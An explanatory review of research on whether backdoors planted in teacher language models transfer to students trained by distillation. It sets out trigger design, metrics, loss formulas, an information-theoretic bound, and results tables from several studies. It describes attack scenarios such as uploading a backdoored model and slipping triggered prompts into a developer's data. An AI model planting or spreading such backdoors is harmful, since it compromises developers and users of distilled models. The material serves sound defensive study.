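# Whether a teacher language model's backdoor passes to students trained on its answers

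## Distilling a student from a backdoored teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger, and developers distil it to get most of its ability in a model that costs less to run. The training makes the student more like the teacher in any behaviour that appears in those outputs, whether or not the developers want it.

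A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model show a target behaviour when a certain trigger is present in the input and behave normally otherwise. The trigger may be a string, a set of words or a kind of input. The target behaviour is whatever the person who planted the rule wants, such as a refusal or an answer in French. If the trigger never appears in the prompts the teacher answers, the student's training data contains no example of the rule at work, and it is far from obvious that the rule could pass to the student.

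Suppose an attacker takes an open chat model, trains it to refuse any request containing a meaningless two-letter string, and uploads the result to a model-sharing site. A developer unaware of this downloads the model and has it answer 3,000 ordinary instructions, such as "Summarise this paragraph" or "Name three rivers in France". The developer then fine-tunes a smaller existing model, which means training it further, on those answers. None of the 3,000 instructions contains the string, so they are trigger-free prompts. Will the smaller model refuse when somebody later types the string?

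The case is close to the experiments in *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), in which backdoored teachers answered 3,000 prompts and the target behaviour was one fixed refusal. In the main condition, however, 5% of the prompts did carry the trigger. Refusal is a harmless stand-in for behaviours an attacker would want more. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) studied teachers that comply with harmful requests once the trigger is present, and *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added triggers that change which target a model favours or which label it gives in a classification task.

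Developers commonly use distillation to train language models. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, whose developers distilled its reasoning data into smaller Qwen and Llama models, and the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, whose smaller models were also distilled. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic describes distillation as "a widely used and legitimate training method" that leading laboratories routinely apply to their own models. In the same post, Anthropic accuses three other laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own models.

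### Measuring a backdoor

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which a model shows the target behaviour. If the developer's teacher gets 100 requests containing the string and refuses 96, its attack success rate is 96%.

The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model still shows the target behaviour. If the teacher refuses 2 of the same 100 requests when the string is missing, the rate is 2%. At that rate, the teacher would put about 60 refusals among its 3,000 answers, and the student would train on all of them. One published backdoored model gave harmful answers to about 13% of harmful requests with no trigger present, and De Muri and colleagues point out that anyone sampling training data from it would soon notice that something was wrong.

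Neither rate shows whether the model reacts to the trigger in particular. A teacher that refuses on the chosen two-letter string might refuse on any odd pair of letters. To find out, a tester inserts control strings, which resemble the trigger but which nobody ever trained as one. Selectivity is the rate of target behaviour on the exact trigger minus the average rate on the control strings:

$$S = A - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} C_j$$

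Here $A$ is the rate on the exact trigger, $K$ is the number of control strings and $C_j$ is the rate on control string $j$. Sumit and colleagues used six controls of the same length as the trigger. The 96% and 2% above are their rounded figures for teachers from the Qwen2.5 family whose trigger could appear anywhere in the instruction. Those teachers also refused on 51% of inputs with a control string, so their selectivity was 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45. Fu and colleagues instead subtract the false trigger rate from the attack success rate. By that measure, the same teachers would score 0.96 − 0.02 = 0.94 and appear to respond almost only to the exact trigger.

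### Text-only distillation and logit distillation

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and samples a token from them. The two main kinds of distillation differ in whether the student learns from the teacher's sampled tokens or from its probabilities.

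Text-only distillation, also known as black-box or sequence distillation, uses the picks. The developer sends each prompt to the teacher and keeps the answer as text. The student then works through that answer from left to right. At every position the training program gives it the prompt and the teacher's answer up to that point, reads off the probability it assigns to the token that the teacher wrote next, and adjusts its weights to raise that probability. The loss for one answer is the cross-entropy on the sampled tokens:

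$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the $T$ tokens of the teacher's answer, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before position $t$. The student, with weights $\theta$, gives probability $q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ to the teacher's token at position $t$. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation of Black-Box Large Language Models*, write the same quantity as the negative log-likelihood of the whole answer. Training averages this quantity over all the prompts.

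In logit distillation the developer also records the teacher's probabilities at each position, and the student has to match them for every possible next token. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two agree:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{q_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

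Here $V$ is the vocabulary, $v$ is any token in it, and $p$ is the teacher's next-token probability. Many developers mix the two losses, as Sumit and colleagues did for their main students.

An invented example shows what the second loss adds. The prompt is the one about French rivers. For the first token of its answer, the teacher gives probability 0.70 to "The", 0.28 to "Three" and 0.02 to "I", which would open a refusal. The student gives the same tokens 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001. If the teacher samples "The", the text-only loss at this position is −log 0.70, about 0.36, and lowering it means raising the probability of "The" and reducing that of the other two tokens, including "I". The KL loss is about 0.04, entirely because the student gives "I" too little probability. Logit distillation therefore immediately pushes the student's probability for "I" up toward the teacher's, even though the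 sampled answer contains no refusal.

The difference between the two losses matters less as the number of samples grows. Averaged over the teacher's random picks at a position, the text-only loss equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the teacher's distribution. The entropy does not depend on the student, so the same student minimizes both losses. But text-only distillation uses only one random draw per position, and an option with a probability of one in ten thousand will probably not appear even once in 3,000 draws.

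In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer, the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position, and the student shifts its own probabilities towards them. Fu and colleagues also reverse the KL divergence, measuring it from the student's distribution to the teacher's. This method too requires the teacher's probabilities, and the developer needs them during training because the student's answers change as it learns.

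Text-only distillation requires only an interface that returns text. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude, notes that outsiders get only text from them. Logit distillation requires the weights, or at least an interface that reports token probabilities. The terms for these kinds of access vary. De Muri and colleagues call access to the probabilities grey-box and access to a model's internal activity white-box, whereas *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses white-box for both. All three papers use black-box for access to text alone.

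Some of the teacher's probabilities are often enough. Mansurov and colleagues kept only the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position, and Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, kept 32. Matching probabilities token by token requires the two models to have the same vocabulary, or nearly so. In practice, developers therefore tend to choose a student from the teacher's own family, whereas a student trained only on the teacher's text can come from any family.

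### Who controls what

The teacher, the prompts, the answers and the student's initial weights all shape the student. The threat depends on which of these the attacker can tamper with.

In the study by De Muri and colleagues, the attacker controls only the teacher. The developer chooses the prompts and trains the student, though the attacker may guess which public dataset the developer will choose, since a few are so popular. In the studies by Fu and by Sumit, the attacker also adds some prompts containing the trigger to the developer's collection. This could happen if the developer gathers prompts from public sources or uses data supplied by the teacher's publisher. The attacker still doesn't write the answers, so the student can learn about the trigger only from what the teacher writes or predicts.

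An attacker who can also write the answers hardly needs a teacher, because ordinary data poisoning, which puts triggered prompts and matching refusals directly into the training set, can plant a backdoor by itself. Sumit and colleagues therefore also trained no-teacher students, comparison models that saw the same prompts with human-written answers, plus the fixed refusal wherever the trigger occurred. If a no-teacher student also ends up with the backdoor, the distilled student's backdoor is poor evidence that anything passed from the teacher.

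The attacker cannot choose the student's starting weights in any of these studies, and an attacker who could would be able to plant the backdoor there directly. The starting weights still matter, because the developer may happen to start from the same model that the attacker modified.

Within these limits, the developer's own set-up decides a good deal. Later results turn on four conditions:

- **Whether the trigger is in the prompts.** A triggered prompt makes the teacher show the target behaviour, and the student then trains on the rule itself. With trigger-free prompts the rule can reach the student only indirectly.
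- **Whether the student sees text or probabilities.** The probabilities reveal what the teacher nearly wrote.
- **Whether teacher and student share a base model**, the pretrained model from which both descend. This matters most for subliminal learning, a student's acquisition of a teacher's trait from outputs that seem unrelated to that trait. Dubiński and colleagues recall an earlier experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a taste for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Belonging to one family is a weaker tie: a small Qwen model and a large one have different starting weights.
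- **How much data the student trains on.** In Dubiński and colleagues' work on a backdoor and number sequences, the student that matched probabilities trained on 90,000 sequences, and the student that saw only sampled text trained on 4.5 million. The two experiments also differed in how the researchers made the teacher and in which parts of the student they trained, so the fifty-fold ratio is no measure of what the missing probabilities cost.

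### Three possible outcomes

The student may inherit the backdoor. De Muri and colleagues taught a Llama 2 teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a composite trigger, made of several common words that rarely appear together. The teacher answered in French on 90% of triggered prompts and 4% of the others. Its student, another Llama 2 model, inherited the backdoor in a less reliable form, answering in French on 63% of triggered prompts and 2% of the others.

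Alternatively, the student may show the target behaviour whether or not the trigger is present. In the same study, a Llama 2 teacher had a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. Its student, a Mistral model from another developer, gave harmful answers to 20.7% of requests with the trigger and 21.1% of requests without it. The triggered rate alone could therefore be mistaken for a weak backdoor. The teacher's backdoor also doesn't explain all of the harmful answers, because distillation can weaken a student's safety training even when the teacher has no backdoor. When De Muri and colleagues distilled a clean Llama 3 teacher, the students gave harmful answers to about 10% of harmful requests, and to about 20% when the distillation prompts were mathematics problems.

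Many students fall between these two. Sumit and colleagues trained Gemma 3 students with the trigger at random places in some prompts. These students still refused on the trigger 79% of the time, but they also refused on control strings 26% of the time, up from 14% in their teachers, so they had learned the rule less precisely. The Qwen2.5 students in the same condition had not learned the rule at all. They refused 16% of triggered inputs, 19% of inputs with a control string and 12% of inputs with nothing added, the last of which was several times their teachers' rate.

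The student may also inherit nothing. In one test by De Muri and colleagues, the teacher gave harmful answers to 93% of harmful requests that ended with a rare trigger. Its student was distilled on ordinary instructions without the trigger. The student gave harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests with the trigger and 1.3% of those without it, compared with roughly 1% for the original model before anyone tampered with it.

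## Why a trigger absent from the prompts usually fails to transfer

Most students trained on trigger-free prompts show no sign of the backdoor. Mansurov and colleagues explain informally that a backdoor is a narrow conditional rule that does not change the teacher's output probabilities when the trigger is absent. A student cannot learn the rule from answers it did not affect. A more exact version of this argument also shows how much the teacher's answers to trigger-free prompts must change before the backdoor could transfer.

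### Two teachers with the same answers

Suppose two developers use the same 3,000 trigger-free prompts, the same starting model and the same training program. One has a teacher that refuses whenever the two-letter string appears. The other has a clean teacher that, on each of the 3,000 prompts, gives every possible answer with the same probability as the backdoored teacher. Both teachers sample their answers, so the two training sets will not match word for word, but both come from the same distribution. Nobody who saw only the answers could guess better than chance which teacher wrote them.

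The finished student depends on its training set, its starting weights and the random choices that the training program makes, such as the order of the examples. All of these have the same distribution for both developers, so the students do too. Let $A$ be anything that may be true of a student, for instance that it refuses more than half of all requests containing the string. Then

$$\Pr(A \mid \text{backdoored teacher}) = \Pr(A \mid \text{clean teacher})$$

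Chat models occasionally refuse harmless requests, so students of the clean teacher may refuse some requests that contain the string. If they refuse 1%, students of the backdoored teacher will also refuse 1% on average. Individual students may still differ by chance, as two students of the same teacher would.

The argument holds however the student learns. The developers could pick another architecture, train for longer, throw out answers that look odd or collect ten million more. As long as both follow the same procedure and the teachers' answers still match, their students will have the same distribution. A shared base model doesn't change this. It may make a student more sensitive to small differences between the two teachers' answers, but here there are none. The exception is a student that starts from the backdoored teacher's own weights, since it has the backdoor before training begins.

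The same reasoning applies to a developer who searches the answers for signs of a backdoor. Any test of the answers would flag the backdoored teacher and its clean version equally often. So if no inspection of the ordinary answers could reveal a backdoor, no student could learn it from them. An attacker who wants the backdoor to spread has to change the teacher's ordinary answers to some degree, and De Muri and colleagues describe the attacker's problem as a balance between transferability and stealth. The attacker has an advantage in practice because the developer rarely has a clean version of the teacher to compare with.

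### Two teachers with nearly the same answers

A real backdoored teacher will hardly ever meet this condition exactly, because the training that plants the backdoor changes weights that the model also uses for ordinary answers. The question is then how large the difference is. KL divergence, which appeared above as a measure of mismatch between teacher and student, can also measure the mismatch between the backdoored teacher $B$ and the clean teacher $C$. For a prompt $x$ it is

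$$D(x) = \sum_{y} P_B(y \mid x) \log \frac{P_B(y \mid x)}{P_C(y \mid x)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible complete answers $y$. Let $e$ be the average of $D(x)$ over the prompts. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

A limit on transfer follows in three steps. The teacher writes each answer independently of the others, so the divergences add up, and the divergence between two whole training sets of $n$ answers is $ne$. Training cannot increase it, because no way of processing data makes it easier to tell where the data came from. The divergence between the two distributions of finished students is therefore also at most $ne$. Finally, Pinsker's inequality states that if two distributions have a divergence of $D$, no event can differ in probability between them by more than $\sqrt{D/2}$. For any fact $A$ about the trained student, this gives

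$$\bigl|\Pr(A \mid B) - \Pr(A \mid C)\bigr| \le \sqrt{\frac{ne}{2}}$$

The table shows the result for $e = 0.000001$, one millionth of a nat per answer. This value is illustrative and was not measured on any teacher.

| Answers ($n$) | Total divergence ($ne$) | Largest possible change in any probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.003 nats | 0.04 |
| 52,000 | 0.052 nats | 0.16 |
| 3.4 million | 3.4 nats | no constraint (the formula gives 1.3) |

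Suppose students of the clean teacher practically never refuse more than half of the requests containing the string. After training on 3,000 answers, a student of the backdoored teacher would then have at most about a 4% chance of refusing more than half. The same limit applies to the attack success rate averaged over many students, which can rise by at most 4 percentage points.

The limit grows only with the square root of $n$, so about 17 times as many answers raise it roughly fourfold. It reaches 1 at two million answers, and beyond that it rules out nothing, because no probability can change by more than 1. The argument is therefore consistent with backdoors passing through subliminal learning when there are enough answers, and Dubiński and colleagues report that they can. Only separate draws from the teacher count towards $n$. Training on the same 3,000 answers five times adds no information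 about the teacher, but collecting five different answers to each prompt does.

A limit above 1 does not mean that the backdoor will transfer. The inequality covers every conceivable training method, including one designed to detect this particular backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning is not designed for that and may well miss differences that a specialised method could exploit.

One millionth of a nat is also a very small difference. Suppose two teachers differ only in how they choose between two openings for an answer. If the clean teacher uses each opening half the time and the backdoored teacher uses one of them 50.07% of the time, the divergence is already about one millionth of a nat. Fine-tuning will usually shift a model's choice of words by more than that, and the shifts accumulate over all the tokens of an answer. At $e = 0.001$ the limit would reach 1 after 2,000 answers. The inequality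 therefore cannot prove that a given dataset is safe, and when a student of a noticeably altered teacher still fails to inherit the backdoor, there must be another reason.

The formula also applies only to sampled text. A student trained only on text has to infer the teacher's probabilities from how often each opening appears, and it is hard to tell 50.07% from 50% that way. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities receives the 50.07% directly, at the first position where it occurs. For logit distillation, the argument therefore holds only in its exact form: if both teachers give the same probabilities at every position in the training data, their students will have the same distribution.

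### What can break the argument

The prompts may contain the trigger, and a developer who does not know the trigger cannot check for it. A meaningless string is unlikely to appear in ordinary instructions unless somebody puts it there, but some triggers are phrases or topics that people do mention. De Muri and colleagues searched Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, for the words that make up the triggers of several published backdoors. The words were absent or rare, occurring in about 1% of instructions, or some 520, although a single word from a longer trigger may not set off the backdoor. When Sumit and colleagues removed every triggered prompt from their own data, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero for every model family and trigger placement.

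Even when a prompt contains the trigger, the teacher's answer may show no sign of the backdoor. Many published backdoors make the model comply with harmful requests. If the trigger appears in a request for a cake recipe, the backdoored teacher supplies the recipe, just as a clean one would. By contrast, a backdoor that makes the model refuse or answer in French would be obvious in the answer.

The teacher may also misfire, showing the target behaviour when the trigger is absent. Suppose a teacher refuses 2% of 3,000 trigger-free prompts, or 60, while a clean version refuses 0.1% of them. The difference in refusals alone would come to about 0.04 nats per answer, and the limit on transfer would reach 1 after about 50 answers. This training set plainly differs from a clean one, but the student can most easily learn from the 60 refusals to refuse more often in general. None of them occurs next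 to the trigger, so they give the student no reason to connect refusing with it.

Lastly, planting the backdoor may have changed the teacher's ordinary answers in subtler ways. The teacher may now write shorter answers, know less or prefer certain words. As with the misfires, these changes can make $e$ large without helping the backdoor to transfer, because a student that learns to write shorter answers learns nothing from that about a two-letter trigger.

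The student can learn the backdoor rule itself only if the changes in the teacher's answers to prompts without the full trigger carry information about how the teacher behaves when the trigger is present. A composite trigger can cause such changes because each of its common words may slightly raise the probability of the target behaviour on its own, and those words appear in prompts without the full trigger. Subliminal learning is another possibility when teacher and student share a base model.

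### Six existing backdoors

De Muri and colleagues tested the argument on backdoors that other researchers had published. They used six backdoored versions of Llama 2, a family of chat models from Meta. Five came from BackdoorLLM, a public collection of backdoored models, and the sixth was uploaded by the researchers who devised it. In all six, the backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.

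De Muri and colleagues then used each of the six as the teacher for a clean Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. The prompts were the Alpaca instructions, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. To measure the backdoors, the researchers gave teachers and students 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, from a benchmark that covers ten kinds of prohibited use. Another language model graded every response from 1 to 5. Only responses that scored above 4 counted as harmful, which excluded those that contained some prohibited content but did not quite carry out the request.

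The table gives the percentage of harmful responses with and without the trigger.

| Backdoor | Kind of trigger | Teacher, with / without | Student, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | one rare word | 23.3 / 2.7 | 0.7 / 3.0 |
| MTBA | any one of several words | 10.3 / 5.0 | 4.3 / 4.3 |
| CTBA | several words together | 36.7 / 5.3 | 3.7 / 4.3 |
| Sleeper | a phrase stating the year | 21.0 / 4.7 | 5.7 / 3.7 |
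| VPI | mention of a certain topic | 19.3 / 3.3 | 5.0 / 2.0 |
| RLHF-p | one rare word at the end | 93.3 / 12.7 | 2.0 / 1.3 |

The teachers' attack success rates ranged from 10.3% to 93.3%, and the students' from 0.7% to 5.7%. For three of the six backdoors, the trigger did not make the student more harmful, and for the other three it raised the rate by 0.7 to 3 percentage points. In the abstract of a later workshop version, De Muri and colleagues conclude that existing attacks "largely fail to transfer" because they use trigger words that rarely occur in typical contexts.

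The backdoor failed to transfer even though these students had the teacher's probabilities, so the failure is not limited to text-only distillation. De Muri and colleagues state that they trained on the teacher's logits, although Mansurov and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of sequence distillation. The 52,000 prompts and the use of a student from the teacher's own model family also favoured transfer. A student trained only on sampled answers would have had less to learn from. In Mansurov and colleagues' own experiments with refusal backdoors, text-only students refused 1.72% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 2.19% for the untouched base models.

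The table is weaker evidence than it appears, however, because five of its six teachers were poorly backdoored. Each of the five gave harmful answers to at most 37% of triggered requests. The trigger raised the MTBA teacher's rate of harmful answers by only 5.3 points, or about 16 responses out of 300, so even a perfect copy of that backdoor would have been hard to see. The VPI trigger raised the teacher's rate by 16 points and the student's by 3. Those 3 points are nine responses and may be noise, or the student may have inherited a weak version of the backdoor, with about a fifth of the teacher's effect.

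The RLHF-p backdoor, planted by tampering with the human feedback used in training, is the most informative case. Its trigger added more than 80 points in the teacher but only 0.7 points, or about two responses, in the student.

The same teacher also provides a check on whether the distillation worked at all, since a student that learned nothing from its teacher would not inherit a backdoor either. On MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, the untampered Llama 2 model answered 46% of questions correctly and the RLHF-p teacher only 38%. This teacher's student also scored 38%, although it had started from a clean model. The other five students scored 45% or 46%, like their teachers. So the RLHF-p teacher's answers, which clearly differed from a clean model's, passed on a broad loss of ability and the teacher's ordinary way of answering, but not the rule about the trigger.

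De Muri and colleagues attribute the failure to the rarity of the trigger words in Alpaca. The six-backdoor test is consistent with that explanation but cannot establish it, because the target behaviour was compliance with harmful requests and Alpaca consists of ordinary instructions. The teachers would have had few occasions to show that behaviour even if the trigger words had been common. Separating the two explanations would require varying the frequency of the trigger words while keeping the target behaviour fixed.

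### Distilling a model with a suppressed ability

Sumit and colleagues recount that researchers proposed distillation in 2020 and 2021 as a way to clean backdoored image classifiers. But others soon designed backdoors to survive it. *BackWeak* (2025) reports that gently fine-tuning a clean teacher is enough to plant a backdoor that reliably passes to students.

Some of the most detailed evidence on what distillation fails to transfer between language models comes from work on unlearning. Unlearning methods try to remove an unwanted ability from a model while preserving the rest. Most only suppress the ability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. The ability remains in the model's weights but doesn't show in its outputs, much like a backdoor when its trigger is absent. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) examined whether such a hidden ability passes to a student in *Distillation Robustifies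 Unlearning*.

Lee and colleagues trained their own small models so that they knew exactly what each had learned. One, with 100 million parameters, learned from equal amounts of English and Korean text. Another, with 300 million parameters, learned English and the four operations of arithmetic. They then used three existing unlearning methods to suppress Korean in the first model and multiplication and division in the second. The most successful method, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its probabilities evenly over all tokens on the unwanted material.

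After MaxEnt, accuracy fell from 87% to 1.3% on multiplication and division, and from 87.5% to 79.5% on addition and subtraction. In the language model, the average loss per token on Korean rose from 3.5 to 12.4, about the loss of a model that guesses at random from its entire vocabulary. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

Lee and colleagues then distilled each suppressed model into a student of the same architecture with random starting weights. They trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities on the original training data, for as many steps as the original training. To find out what remained of the unwanted ability, they fine-tuned the suppressed models and the students on Korean or on multiplication and division for 500 steps. They repeated this at ten learning rates and took the best result an attacker could have obtained at each point.

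The suppressed models recovered the ability quickly, while the students took much longer. In some cases a student relearned it almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the unwanted material. The suppressed ability had therefore not passed from teacher to student, even though the student had access to all of the teacher's probabilities.

RMU, a method that disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its outputs, left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction. The student resisted relearning better than this teacher did, but the improvement was smaller than with the other methods. Lee and colleagues suggest that the success of distillation depends on how well the teacher forgets the target skill while keeping its others. The remaining 6.8% accuracy resembles a backdoored teacher's misfires, because in both cases some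 of the unwanted behaviour still appears in the outputs.

#### The student's starting weights

The random starting weights were essential. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues distilled a teacher that had learned only English into two students. One started with random weights, and the other started as a copy of the model that had learned both languages. After training, both students matched the teacher's probabilities almost perfectly on English and Korean text.

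When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the two students on Korean, the student with random starting weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only teacher. The student that started as a bilingual model regained it much faster, even though the two students' outputs had been nearly the same. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern. Training a model to produce clean outputs evidently does not remove what its weights already contain.

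Between these extremes, Lee and colleagues tried damaging the suppressed model's weights in part before distilling into them:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. A larger $\alpha$ made the ability harder to recover, but the student needed more training to regain its other skills. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation.

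The method was harder to apply to an existing model. Lee and colleagues used it on Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the model became more resistant to relearning, but its MMLU score fell from 55% to 49%. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the score fell to 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give. They blame the small amount of distillation data, about 0.015% of what Google used to train the model.

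A developer who distils a chat model usually starts with an existing model as the student, rather than random weights. This matters a great deal for an ability such as Korean, since most existing models already have some. It matters less for a backdoor, because an ordinary clean model has never learned to refuse on a particular two-letter string and so starts without the backdoor, as a model with random weights would. The danger comes when the developer fine-tunes the attacker's own model, or a copy of it, on clean answers. That student could keep the backdoor even if its ordinary answers became indistinguishable from a clean teacher's.

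#### How far the comparison goes

A suppressed ability differs from an untriggered backdoor in what the student sees. Lee and colleagues' distillation data included plenty of Korean and multiplication, and the teacher's predictions on both were useless, so the student was trained directly to perform badly on them. The equivalent for a backdoor would be prompts that contain the trigger, paired with normal answers from the teacher. Prompts without the trigger provide no such training, so the student's response to the trigger depends on what it learned before and how it generalises from the data it does see.

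A language also takes much more learning than a backdoor. A student with random weights would need a great deal of text to learn Korean, so it is unlikely to learn it from faint hints in a teacher's probabilities. A backdoor is a single association between a trigger and a behaviour, so much weaker evidence might be enough to create it. A student's failure to inherit a whole language therefore does not show that it would also have missed a two-letter rule.

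Lee and colleagues' test, which measures how quickly a model relearns an ability, would not work for backdoors. Slow relearning is good evidence that an ability is gone, because a model that still had it would recover it quickly. But a clean model can also learn a simple backdoor quickly, so learning speed would be weak evidence of whether the student had already inherited it. The direct test is to put the trigger in the prompt and compare the student's responses with those of a student whose teacher was clean.

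## When triggered prompts enter the distillation data

If the developer's prompts contain the trigger, the student can learn the backdoor directly, because it trains on triggered prompts paired with the teacher's refusals. This amounts to data poisoning, except that the backdoored teacher writes the poisoned answers and the developer adds them to the training set.

A single triggered prompt and its refusal do not show the student what caused the refusal. Suppose the prompt is "Name three rivers in France" with the trigger string at the end. The student could connect the refusal with that string, with any odd ending, or with rivers. Normal answers to other prompts about rivers soon rule out rivers, but odd endings remain a possible cause because no other prompt has one. The student may therefore learn a narrower or broader rule than its teacher's.

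### One rare string in three model families

Sumit and colleagues measured how narrow the student's rule is. They used the same trigger, a rare two-letter string, and the same refusal throughout, and varied only whether the string appeared in a random gap between words or at the end of the instruction.

The teachers had 3 or 4 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. Each student came from the same family as its teacher. The Qwen students had 0.5 billion parameters, and the others had 1 billion. The researchers trained three teachers for each combination of family and trigger position, or 18 in all. Each teacher answered 3,000 prompts, 150 of which carried the trigger in the position the teacher had learned.

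The test used 120 new instructions in eight versions: one with the trigger, six each with a different control string, and one with nothing added. Every model answered each version eight times, for 7,680 answers per model. An answer counted as a refusal only if it began with the exact wording of the planted refusal.

The table gives the percentage of refusals on the trigger, on the control strings and on unchanged instructions, averaged over three teachers or students.

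| Family and placement | Teacher: trigger / control / neither | Student: trigger / control / neither | Selectivity, teacher to student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3 / 51.4 / 2.2 | 16.1 / 18.6 / 12.0 | 0.450 to −0.026 |
| Llama, random | 99.5 / 38.3 / 0.8 | 47.4 / 28.4 / 8.1 | 0.612 to 0.190 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9 / 14.1 / 0.2 | 79.2 / 25.5 / 5.8 | 0.858 to 0.537 |
| Qwen, appended | 99.5 / 99.0 / 0.3 | 95.0 / 43.7 / 4.5 | 0.005 to 0.513 |
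| Llama, appended | 100.0 / 70.6 / 0.1 | 96.9 / 5.8 / 0.1 | 0.294 to 0.910 |
| Gemma, appended | 99.7 / 13.1 / 0.1 | 97.4 / 16.9 / 1.3 | 0.866 to 0.805 |

With random placement, all nine students were less selective than their teachers. The Qwen students did not learn the rule. About 7% of the answers in their training data were refusals, counting the 150 on triggered prompts and about 60 misfires, and these students apparently learned to refuse occasionally, regardless of the prompt. Doubling the number of triggered prompts only made them refuse more often in general. They then refused 35% of triggered inputs, 34% of inputs with a control string and 20% of unchanged ones.

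When the trigger came at the end of the instruction, all six Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers. The Qwen teachers refused on almost any odd pair of letters in that position. Their students refused on the control strings less than half as often, but still did so 44% of the time, which is far from a precise backdoor. The Llama students came close to a precise backdoor, refusing 97% of the time on the trigger and 6% of the time on the control strings. The Gemma teachers were already precise, and their students differed little from them.

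A student could learn a more precise backdoor than its teacher's because the 3,000 prompts contained no control strings, so the training answers never showed the teacher refusing on one.

Sumit and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference between placements but have not established it. A trigger at the end always has the same position and similar surroundings, so the 150 examples give a consistent signal, whereas a trigger in the middle appears in 150 different surroundings and the common pattern is harder for a small model to learn.

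The result was different when Sumit and colleagues used an eight-word sentence as the trigger instead of the string. The sentence was a polite request to bear a certain circumstance in mind, and the controls were other polite requests. The Qwen students refused on the trigger sentence 96% of the time, almost as often as their teachers, but they also refused on 56% of the controls, compared with 45% for the teachers. Most of the increase came from requests about the form of the answer, such as a request for an explanation, on which the teachers refused about 7% of the time and the students about 27%. A user could trigger the backdoor in such a student just by politely asking for more detail.

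### What the teacher contributes

The researchers trained the no-teacher students on human-written answers plus the 150 fixed refusals to test whether those triggered examples alone were enough to plant the backdoor. For two conditions, they also trained text-only students. The table compares the selectivity of all three kinds of student.

| Family and placement | No teacher | Teacher's text only | Text and probabilities |
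|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | −0.012 | not trained | −0.026 |
| Llama, random | 0.030 | 0.108 | 0.190 |
| Gemma, random | 0.098 | not trained | 0.537 |
| Qwen, appended | 0.013 | 0.398 | 0.513 |
| Llama, appended | 0.886 | not trained | 0.910 |
| Gemma, appended | 0.771 | not trained | 0.805 |

Llama and Gemma students trained without a teacher learned the appended trigger almost as well as those trained with one, refusing 87% to 93% of the prompts that contained it. The three Llama teachers' selectivity ranged from 0.09 to 0.61, but their students all ended up near 0.91. The students evidently learned the rule from the examples rather than copying the teacher's version.

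The backdoored teacher is still a threat, because in a real distillation it writes the 150 refusals, which the attacker cannot write directly. For these two families, the student needs little else from the teacher to learn the backdoor. Checking the teacher would not help against an attacker who could also write the answers.

The Qwen student, the smallest of the three, could not learn the appended trigger from the examples alone. It refused on the trigger only about 10% of the time without a teacher, 62% with the teacher's text, and 95% with both the text and the probabilities. Students trained with text only also refused on about 22% of inputs with a control string, compared with 44% for students that also had the probabilities. Even relative to their refusals on the trigger, the text-only students made fewer of these mistaken refusals. About three quarters of the teacher's contribution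 to selectivity came through text. These figures suggest that the probabilities mainly made the backdoor stronger, although Sumit and colleagues write that they sharpen it.

The no-teacher and text-only students were trained on practically the same refusals to the same 150 prompts, so the gap between them must come from the other 2,850 answers, which contained hardly any refusals. Sumit and colleagues propose that the teacher's answers are easier to learn because teacher and student belong to the same family and write in a similar style. The students' average training loss was between 0.6 and 1.0 on the teacher's text and about 2 on the human answers. A student with less to learn from the ordinary examples may have more capacity left for the few unusual ones.

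The ordinary answers might also carry some information about the backdoor. They do not pass it on by themselves, since students trained without any triggered prompts had a selectivity of almost exactly zero, but they might help a student that also sees the trigger. Sumit and colleagues propose testing their explanation by rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style. A more direct comparison would use answers from a clean Qwen teacher, with the refusals added on the 150 triggered prompts. If the backdoor passed equally well with these answers, the ease of learning would explain the gap.

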